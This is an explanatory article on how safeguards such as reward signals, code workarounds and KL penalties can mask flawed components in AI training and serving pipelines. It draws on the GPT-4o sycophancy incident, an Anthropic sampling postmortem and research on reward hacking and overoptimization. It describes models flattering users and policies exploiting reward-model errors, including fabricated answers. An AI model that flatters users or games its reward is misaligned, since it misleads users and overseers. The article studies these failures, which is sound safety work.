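# When safeguards hide faulty components in AI training pipelines

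## What it means for a safeguard to hide a flaw

Companies train and deploy AI models through a pipeline of parts that each do one job. Some parts score the model's answers during training, others remove bad data, and others block harmful requests once the public can use the model. Engineers can test one part, or component, alone. They can also run an end-to-end evaluation, which tests the finished model or the assembled system with every part in place. Sometimes a component makes serious mistakes but the whole performs as well as before, because another part contains the damage. Engineers call this masking. Developers rely on end-to-end results when they decide whether to release a model, and a masked flaw can show up later, when somebody changes the part that was containing it.

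OpenAI ran into something close to this in April 2025. On April 24 and 25 it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began fully reverting to the previous version on Monday. The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2.

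The update combined several changes, including some that made better use of user feedback, fresher data, and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before merging them into one model, and it wrote that each of these "had looked beneficial individually." One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some answers more likely and others less likely. This one had an obvious use, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it could also favor agreement, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check."

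The new model did well on most of OpenAI's tests. Results were generally good on the offline evaluations, which run the model on stored sets of prompts, including the evaluations of behavior. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety evaluations focused on direct harm by malicious users, which doesn't include a model agreeing too much. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, and others worried more about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to probe for sycophancy, and no deployment evaluation measured it, although OpenAI was researching related matters such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the test results against the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

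The A/B test was also weak because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that now fed the reward. If training rewards a model for getting thumbs-up ratings, the model will do well on a test that counts them, even if it has become worse in other ways. OpenAI acknowledged only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, so the point about shared data is a small inference from its description.

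### The parts of a training pipeline

A language model starts as a pre-trained base model, which has learned to continue text but does not yet answer questions reliably. OpenAI describes two further stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Researchers call the model at this stage a policy, meaning that it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt.

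The scores can come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual formulation, the reward model assigns each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that converts the difference into a probability. Once trained, the reward model can score far more responses than people could read. Its score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality of the response, which nobody can measure directly at scale.

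Some tasks have a right answer, so developers can train on them without a preference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses mathematics problems with known solutions, or programming tasks with test suites, and a checker (called a "verifier" in papers) marks each response right or wrong. The checker may be a few lines of code or another language model, and it too makes mistakes. Training loses a little information if the checker rejects a correct answer because of a stray bracket, but it's worse if the checker accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, because the policy can learn to produce that phrase. An error that the policy can learn to trigger for reward is called an exploitable error.

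Around these sources of reward sit several other parts.

| Part | Where it sits | What it does | How it can err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | On training data; on requests and answers after release | Removes items that match a rule or a label | Passes toxic text that avoids the listed words |
| Reward model | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Scores responses by predicted preference | Overrates flattery |
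| Checker | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Marks responses right or wrong | Rejects a correct answer in an odd format |
| Regularizer | Inside the training objective | Makes some kinds of change in the policy costly | Carries too little weight to hold the policy back |
| Classifier | Data preparation; deployment | Sorts prompts or responses into classes, such as harmful and harmless | Misses a harmful request in a rare language |
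| Monitor | Training runs; deployment | Watches for warning signs and alerts people or stops the activity | Overlooks misbehavior spread over many steps |

The most common regularizer in this setting is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of the reference policy. The reference policy is the model from which reinforcement learning started.

In deployment, the surrounding components can respond in place of the model that people think they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what happened when outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Classifiers screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. If a prompt was flagged, the system either refused it or sent it to a weaker model, Claude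 Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. The resulting scores describe the whole system quite well, but on flagged prompts they contain no information about Fable 5.

Whether a part counts as a suspect component or a safeguard depends on the question. GPT-4o's primary reward signal was a component with its own errors, but it acted as a safeguard relative to the thumbs signal.

### A definition and a test

A safeguard masks a component's flaw when three conditions hold together:

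1. The component errs on inputs that matter, which means inputs that it will meet in training or in use, and on which its mistakes would change the outcome if nothing intervened.
2. The safeguard blocks the effect of those mistakes or keeps it small.
3. The end-to-end result stays within its normal range, the spread that developers would expect from a sound pipeline.

The definition contains a claim about what would happen otherwise, and an experiment can check it: weaken the safeguard and see whether the flaw appears. The experiment needs some care, because safeguards usually do useful work of their own, and taking one away can hurt the result even when every other part is sound. The clean comparison therefore has four cells. Write Q(c, s) for the end-to-end score with the flawed component c and the safeguard s at its usual strength. Let c* be a corrected version of the component, s⁻ the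 weakened safeguard, and ε the normal variation between runs. For a flaw that lowers the score, masking then means

Q(c*, s) − Q(c, s) ≤ ε, while Q(c*, s⁻) − Q(c, s⁻) > ε.

With the safeguard at full strength, correcting the component makes no visible difference. With the safeguard weakened, it does.

In an invented example, a reward model overrates long answers and the pipeline cuts off every answer at 300 words. With the limit, the finished model scores 80 on a benchmark whether training used the flawed reward model or a corrected one. Without the limit, it scores 78 with the corrected reward model and 65 with the flawed one. The limit by itself adds 2 points, and the flaw it was hiding lowers the score by 13. An experimenter who removed the limit only from the flawed pipeline would see a 15-point drop and blame all of it on the reward model.

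Researchers often don't have a corrected component to compare against. They can instead add a known error to a working component and check whether the end-to-end result changes. They can also weaken the safeguard in steps, which is more informative than removing it entirely because a pipeline with no safeguard may fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Experiments that remove or change one part and measure the difference are called ablations.

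Q has to be a measure that the flaw affects. Otherwise, the four cells will all look alike, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the component is fine. For example, a mathematics benchmark may give the same score to a flattering model and a blunt one.

### Harmless errors, missing tests and coincidences

Some errors are harmless even without a safeguard. If a checker misreads Roman numerals but the policy never writes answers in them, the error has no effect, and weakening every safeguard will not reveal it. The error could still matter later, because training changes what the policy writes.

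Other flaws go unnoticed because nobody has a test for them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes one such flaw in the company's coding tool. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the tool's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives with every request. The instruction limited text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each, this time with a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The earlier tests had missed the damage, but no safeguard was hiding it, so adding the right evaluation was enough to reveal it.

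The same post describes a flaw hidden by coincidence rather than by a safeguard. On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning from a session once, after an hour of inactivity. Because of a bug, the tool kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, partly because an unrelated change in how the tool displays the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the builds meant for outside users. The display change wasn't meant to protect against anything, so this case falls outside the definition. The distinction matters for planning tests because engineers can list a system's safeguards and weaken them on purpose, but they have no such list of coincidences.

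### Fault masking and latent failure in engineering

Computer engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is a standard reference for their vocabulary and distinguishes faults, errors and failures. Roughly, a fault is a cause, such as a broken transistor or a mistaken line of code. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is what the user notices when the service goes wrong. Fault masking stops this sequence before the user notices anything.

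The textbook way to hide a fault is triple modular redundancy. Three copies of a circuit compute the same result, and a voting circuit passes on the majority's answer. When one copy breaks, the other two still form a majority, so the output stays correct. SAPO, a computer that Antonín Svoboda built in Czechoslovakia in 1951, used this kind of voting to deal with memory errors. Such machines are designed to hide faults, and engineers call this property fault tolerance.

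Fault tolerance satisfies all three conditions above, so it is a kind of masking, but a desirable one. It differs from the troublesome cases because people know about the masking. The designers decided in advance which faults to mask and how many, and a voting circuit can report which copy was outvoted, so that somebody replaces it before another one breaks. Without that report, nobody would know that the machine can now tolerate fewer faults. Similarly, a heavy truck can lose one of its many tires with little effect, so the driver may not notice until a second tire fails, unless a pressure sensor gives a warning.

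More subtly, one component can hide another's flaws. Suppose component B uses the output of component A and tolerates A's mistakes. Years later, an engineer replaces B with a stricter version, and the system breaks at once. Everyone suspects the new B, and only a long investigation traces the problem to A.

The aviation term for A's condition during those years is "latent failure", a failure that has happened but that nobody has detected. The US rule *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a "significant latent failure" as one that would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more specific failures or events. The Federal Register (2024) also lists the term "Catastrophic Single Latent Failure Plus One", for the case in which a hidden failure would lead to catastrophe after only one more failure.

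Fault masking refers to what the safeguard does, and latent failure refers to the component's condition while its fault is hidden. In an AI pipeline, the "plus one" can be a routine update that weakens the safeguard. AI developers deliberately build layers that can cover for one another, but they do not treat this as a reason to accept a bad layer. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, but that Claude should still behave appropriately when other layers fail.

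### A workaround that hid a compiler fault

The clearest documented case of masking at an AI company occurred in the software that serves a finished model to users, not in training. The main account is *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which Anthropic published in September 2025 after a month of complaints about the quality of Claude's answers.

Claude writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then drawing one at random. To avoid nonsense, the sampling code first keeps only the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Finding these tokens exactly was slow on Google's TPU chips, where the model is spread over many processors, so Anthropic used a faster operation called approximate top-k. Its approximations should have affected only the least likely tokens, where errors hardly matter.

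In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for what looked like a different problem. At temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose the most probable token, the code occasionally dropped that token. The engineers later traced the problem to mismatched arithmetic. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable were comparing slightly different numbers, and that token could be dropped.

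In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove this mismatch. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround, and the new code went live on August 26. The change exposed a deeper fault in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations and could drop the most probable token. The workaround had unintentionally hidden this fault for eight months.

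All three conditions seem to hold. The top-k operation erred on ordinary requests. The workaround, which engineers had built to fix a different symptom, blocked the effect. The resulting loss of quality began only in late August. Removing the workaround served as the counterfactual test, though Anthropic ran it unintentionally and it affected customers. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of its smaller models, and thought it likely for Claude Opus 3 and some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, though engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, dates the disturbance for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5.

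The deployment that removed the workaround also rewrote the code around it, so timing alone can't separate the effects of the two changes. Two other bugs were degrading Claude's answers in the same weeks, and one of them affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst hour, so the volume of complaints doesn't measure the top-k fault. Better evidence came from a short program Anthropic's engineers wrote, which reproduces the fault in the top-k operation by itself and gives correct results on an ordinary processor. They passed it to the team responsible for the compiler.

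A test like that could in principle have found the fault at any time, even with the workaround in place. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", the small automatic checks that programmers attach to single pieces of code. He noted that the published program only prints its output, and that Anthropic's planned remedies relied on more evaluations of the model. His criticism has merit, but a unit test would have needed the right conditions to catch the fault, which came and went with the batch size, the operations run before or after it, and even the use of debugging tools.

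After August 26, users noticed the degradation before the company's evaluations detected it, even though the workaround was gone. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog entry on the postmortem, quotes the company's partial explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes." Because the model tends to recover after one bad token, a benchmark that checks only the final answer may miss the error. The model's robustness therefore also hid the fault that the workaround had hidden. The good evaluation results of the preceding eight months were weak evidence that sampling worked, because the same evaluations also looked good when it did not.

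Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4, which stopped the symptoms there. Its engineers fixed the underlying flaw by switching to exact top-k after they found that it no longer had its old speed penalty.

### How far the GPT-4o case fits

The GPT-4o update fits the definition less neatly. The thumbs signal erred on inputs that matter, since OpenAI says user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and the primary reward signal plausibly acted as the safeguard. But the definition also requires the end-to-end result to stay normal, and whether it did depends on which model one considers.

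Masking could have occurred when OpenAI tested each change separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer. The thumbs signal alone adds 0.6, leaving a net penalty of 0.4. A second change alone adds 0.5, leaving a net penalty of 0.5. With both changes in one model, the flattering answer gets a net reward of 0.1. Each change passes its own test because the primary signal outweighs its effect, but the combination fails even though the primary signal is unchanged. That would be masking in the strict sense, and it would explain how changes that looked beneficial one at a time could add up to a sycophantic model.

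In the combined model, however, nothing contained the flaw any longer. It affected the finished product's behavior, and users found it within days. The evaluations looked normal because none of them measured sycophancy, so the launch decision is a case of a missing test, much like the 25-word instruction in Claude Code.

The missing test also weakens the argument for masking at the earlier stage. If no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, the thumbs signal could have "looked beneficial individually" in either of two situations. The primary signal may have held the thumbs signal in check until the merger, or the model with the thumbs signal alone may already have been more sycophantic than its predecessor. Distinguishing between them would require training models with and without the thumbs signal, first with the primary signal at its old influence and then with that influence reduced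 in steps, and measuring sycophancy in each. OpenAI's post reports no such runs, and it describes its explanation as an "early assessment" and as something the company believes. The Anthropic case is stronger because the safeguard was removed and the fault was also found in the component by itself.

OpenAI's remedies address the part of the account that is certain. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. These measures should catch a sycophantic model before release, but they would not reveal which other tendencies the primary reward signal is still holding back.

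## How a KL penalty can hide errors in a reward model

OpenAI's post doesn't give the numbers needed to calculate how strongly GPT-4o's primary reward signal held back the thumbs signal. The effect of a KL penalty on a reward model's errors can be calculated, because a short formula gives the policy that training aims for. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the penalty's main purpose in RLHF is to limit the consequences of these errors by keeping the policy close to responses that the reward model scores accurately enough. The errors stay in the reward model, and developers often change the penalty for unrelated reasons.

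### The objective and its optimum

Developers who use a KL penalty look for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from π, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E means the average over prompts and responses. π_ref is the reference policy, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy almost never gave. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

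Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the solution, though with an inverted β. In the notation used here it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r and put the result into J. For each prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*.

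Training multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If one response scores 10 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(10/β).

Reward and β appear only as the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward changes the exponent to 2r/β, which equals r/(β/2), so it has the same effect as halving the penalty. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) therefore uses a relative penalty, the coefficient divided by the reward scale. Readers can tell little from a report that a team trained with β = 0.1 unless it also gives the reward scale.

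### One overrated response at three settings

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad response once in a million answers. The reward model awards it 10 points that it doesn't deserve, and every other response scores 0. The formula then gives these results:

| β | Factor exp(10/β) | Probability of the bad response | Average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |
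| 1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% | 9.98 | 13.8 |

The reward model is the same in all three rows. At β = 2, the bad response is 148 times as common as before but still very rare, and a test of 1,000 samples has about a 14% chance of containing it at least once. The average reward and the KL barely move, so the problem doesn't show up in the training logs either. At β = 1, the same test would contain the response about 22 times. The policy gives the bad response half the time at a β of roughly 0.72, and almost always at β = 0.5.

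This is masking in the strict sense of the four-cell comparison. With a corrected reward model, the bad response would have a probability of at most one in a million. On an end-to-end test that only the bad response fails, correcting the reward model would therefore raise the pass rate by 99.8 percentage points at β = 0.5, but by only 0.015 points at β = 2, far less than the normal variation between runs.

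The penalty limits the effect of deserved rewards just as much as undeserved ones. If the rare response had deserved its 10 points, β = 2 would keep it equally rare. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions from retrieved documents and can earn reward by copying sentences from them. At every positive β, the optimal policy still favors whatever raises the reward, so a larger β reduces both the copying and the legitimate gain.

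The formula describes where training leads, but a real run may stop well short of it. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. A run that draws 200,000 responses from a policy close to the reference has about an 18% chance of drawing the bad one. Until it does, the bad response can become more likely only if training rewards similar responses. The limited number of samples is therefore a second, accidental safeguard, which weakens as training gets longer.

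### A bound on the average error

The example has one bad response, but a general bound covers a whole distribution of errors. Let e(x, y) be the reward model's score minus the true reward. Assume that under the reference policy this error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which roughly means that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the KL between the trained policy and the reference policy is at most ε, then

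|average error after training − average error before| ≤ σ√(2ε).

Mroueh proves the inequality for rewards, and the same proof works for errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short version. It uses the standard result that the average of any function f under a new distribution is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. The proof sets f to t times the difference between the error and its old average, where t is any positive number. The sub-Gaussian assumption then bounds the logarithm by t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the average error rises by at most ε/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2ε). Applying the same argument to the negative of the error gives the same limit on how far the average can fall.

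With σ = 1 point, a budget of 0.02 nats allows the average error to shift by up to 0.2 points, 0.5 nats allows 1 point, and 8 nats allows 4 points. Halving the permitted shift requires cutting the budget to a quarter. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) calculates how the budget relates to β. If the rewards have scale σ_r, the KL that maximizes the penalized bound is σ_r²/(2β²), which is exactly the KL of the optimum when rewards are normally distributed. Halving β therefore quadruples the KL and doubles the permitted shift in average error.

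The bound limits an average, and a small average can hide serious errors on a few responses. The average shift can be only 0.1 points even if the reward model overrates one in a hundred of the policy's responses by 10 points.

It also requires knowing σ, and hence the tail of the error distribution, where samples from the reference policy rarely fall. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a bound based on a more familiar quantity, the root-mean-square error on the distribution that supplied the reward model's training data. The bound multiplies this error by a coverage factor, which grows as the policy moves to responses that are rare in those data. In the example, if the training data came from the reference policy, the root-mean-square error is 0.01 points. The coverage factor is 1.01 at β = 2, about 22 at β = 1 and about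 1,000 at β = 0.5, where the bound of 10 points almost equals the actual average error. A benchmark on a fixed set of responses can estimate the root-mean-square error but not the coverage factor.

### Where the bound fails

Kwa and colleagues show that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, without being any better than the reference policy in true quality. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

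A policy can produce responses with errors above a high threshold t with probability c/t. These responses add at least c to the average reward, however high the threshold. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t)/q), where q is the probability of such a response under the reference policy. If q = 1/t² and c = 10, then at a threshold of 1,000 the policy gives these responses 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. At a threshold of one million, it gives them once in 100,000 responses and the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, but they still add at least 10 points to the average reward. This doesn't work if the errors are normally distributed, because q then shrinks so fast that the divergence rises with t.

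The formula for the optimum also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. The sum Z(x) is then infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum, whatever the value of β. The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues find nearly the same split between heavy-tailed and light-tailed cases when they select responses whose reward exceeds a threshold.

The paper's result for light tails is more surprising. If true quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without bound as β approaches zero, so weakening the penalty would improve the model. But independence is a strong assumption, and according to the paper, it seems not to hold in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer's length.

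Mroueh points out that most real reward models have no maximum score, since the last layer can output any number. To check for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on tens of thousands of random or machine-written token sequences. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. The researchers also searched for sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the reward by only about 0.02 points. These results are mildly reassuring, but light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and the two models are small and old by now. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a low KL exist. Ordinary training may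 never find them, and a hard cap on the reward rules this failure out.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the classic experiment on how a policy exploits a reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, the three OpenAI researchers replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Unlike in real RLHF, they could measure the true reward cheaply at any point in training.

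They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, the fitted gold curves were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

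The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly the errors lower the score later. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, more proxy reward would always bring more gold reward on average. The gold scores fell, so the proxy's errors must have been more harmful than such noise. The researchers mainly suspected features such as length, which correlate with quality in the reward model's training data but stop doing so at the extremes.

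Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs and varied it in one set. At any given distance from the policy's starting point, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably raise the gold score, so the reward log made the policy look better than it was. The stronger penalty also made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits how quickly a policy can change, which slows its movement away from the start even when the penalty is zero.

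If the result holds generally, a good model from a run with a strong penalty shows that the run stopped at a good point on the curve, but it gives little evidence of how the reward model behaves further along.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and the formula described their win rates well. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and concluded that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 then roughly doubles the budget and raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The logarithmic family fitted their data far better than a square root or a straight line, although the fits were nearly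 tied for the smallest proxies. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples, so the law still needs to be tested in actual reinforcement learning. If the law holds there, a team that halves β, and so quadruples the KL, must raise its number of comparisons to the fourth power to stay within budget.

### Signs in the training logs

Real pipelines have no gold model, so developers have to rely on what they can log. The clearest sign of trouble is a reward that rises while an independent judge's score falls. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) used this sign to classify training runs, with small policies about the size of GPT-2, 64 prompts and two commercial language models as judges. For each prompt, Abahana compared successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). A change counted as reward hacking if the reward rose and the main judge's score fell, optimization collapse if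 both fell, and "conservative stagnation" if neither moved. A separate flag marked cases in which the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions.

One reply about tax software is an example of the first category. After 1,000 training steps, it named H&R Block and TurboTax. At the next checkpoint, 200 steps later, it named "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score went up, while one judge's rating fell from 6 to 2 and the other's from 7 to 4.

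The counts for the PPO runs are more awkward for anyone who would judge a penalty by how few failures it allows:

| β | Comparisons | Reward hacking | Conservative stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.001 | 256 | 7.4% | 28.1% |
| 0.005 | 128 | 0.8% | 77.3% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.8% | 52.3% |
| 0.03 | 128 | 9.4% | 35.2% |

The run at β = 0.005 had only one case of hacking, but it hardly tested the reward model because the policy stayed so close to the reference policy. On 77% of the comparisons, neither score changed by more than one part in a hundred million, which almost certainly means that the model gave the same answer as before. The reward and the judge's score improved together in only one case. In the run at β = 0.03, excluding the comparisons where the scores didn't change, 12 of the remaining 83 (14%) were hacking, almost the same as the 15% in the run without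 a penalty.

These figures can't establish the effect of β, since the runs differed in other settings and Abahana did not repeat them with new random seeds. Many of the shifts were also small, and ignoring those of less than 0.2 points cuts the total number of hacking cases from 127 to 86. The study is better evidence that averages can hide hacking. In 3 of 12 settings, the averages over all prompts showed no hacking at any step, although individual prompts did.

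Other researchers look for unusual responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to compress each response into a few features that matter for preference. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacking responses lay far from the supervised model's responses in this compressed space. The researchers therefore measure the share of responses that a statistical test flags as outliers, and propose using it as a warning sign to stop a run early. They also argue that KL penalties restrict the policy too much by penalizing every change in probability, harmful or not.

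A large KL can be a warning sign. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that, in experiments with image generators, a large and unstable KL usually accompanied severe reward hacking. A low KL is weaker evidence that the reward model is sound, because it can also mean that the policy has barely moved or that a rare response is slowly becoming more common, as in the β = 2 row of the example.

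### Is a bounded error a solved error?

A developer could reasonably argue that none of this is a problem. No reward model is perfect, and users interact with the finished policy, not the reward model. If the errors have light tails and the KL divergence stays within a budget, the damage has a known limit, just as a computer that takes a majority vote of three circuits still works when one is broken. The developer might also see little reason to pay for a better reward model when adding a penalty takes one line of code.

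The objection holds for a pipeline that never changes. But the limit depends on the particular combination of reward model, reward scale, β and length of training. Pipelines change all the time, and most of the changes that affect the limit don't look like removing a safeguard.

The most obvious way to weaken a KL penalty is to lower its coefficient, β. Developers do this to speed up learning, but it can make the model perform worse. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move to a target viewpoint in a scene, starting from a success rate of 24.8%. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 15.0% with β = 0.05 and 9.4% with β = 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the damage but did not hide it. Nobody ran the same settings with a corrected reward, so the reward may not be the only cause of the decline.

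Longer training can have the same effect as a lower β. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps quadruples the KL and doubles the permitted shift in error. *AGPO* (2026) compared three very small penalties on mathematics problems and got its best results with no penalty, for example 77.2% against 76.3% on one benchmark. It also reports that performance declined noticeably when training without the penalty continued for hundreds of steps, which a comparison at the end of a short run would have missed.

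Some teams train in rounds, using the model from each round as the reference policy for the next. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that, if the reward stays the same, m rounds at a penalty of β are equivalent to one round at β/m. Four rounds at β = 2 would raise the probability of the bad response in the example from one in a million to 99.8%, even though every configuration file would show the safe setting. Collecting new preference data and retraining the reward model between rounds could catch the error.

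The training algorithm can also rescale rewards automatically. GRPO, which is commonly used to train reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every score then has no effect. But if a group's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the division makes the differences between them ten times larger, and a β of 0.04 acts like 0.004 on the original scale. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the original rewards, on prompts where the reward model's scores differ least.

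A KL penalty may be present in the code and do nothing. Training programs can't compute the KL over all possible texts, so they estimate it from samples. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the estimate usually goes into the reward in PPO and into the loss in GRPO. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the simplest estimate, the logarithm of the probability ratio, goes into the loss, its gradient is zero on average. The logged KL is correct, but the penalty doesn't pull the policy back. In the paper's experiments, this arrangement made training unstable at several values of β. The estimate common in GRPO also has a biased gradient, though training with it stayed stable.

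Ordinary bugs are possible too. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes one in TRL, a widely used training library, where a line meant to correct the KL estimate used an average over the whole response instead of a value for each token. The loss fell and the metrics looked healthy while the gradients were wrong. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification, and Bajaj concludes that no measurement during training could have revealed it. Testing the part by itself probably could have. Shah and colleagues built a toy model small enough to calculate the true gradient exactly, which made the biased estimates easy to see.

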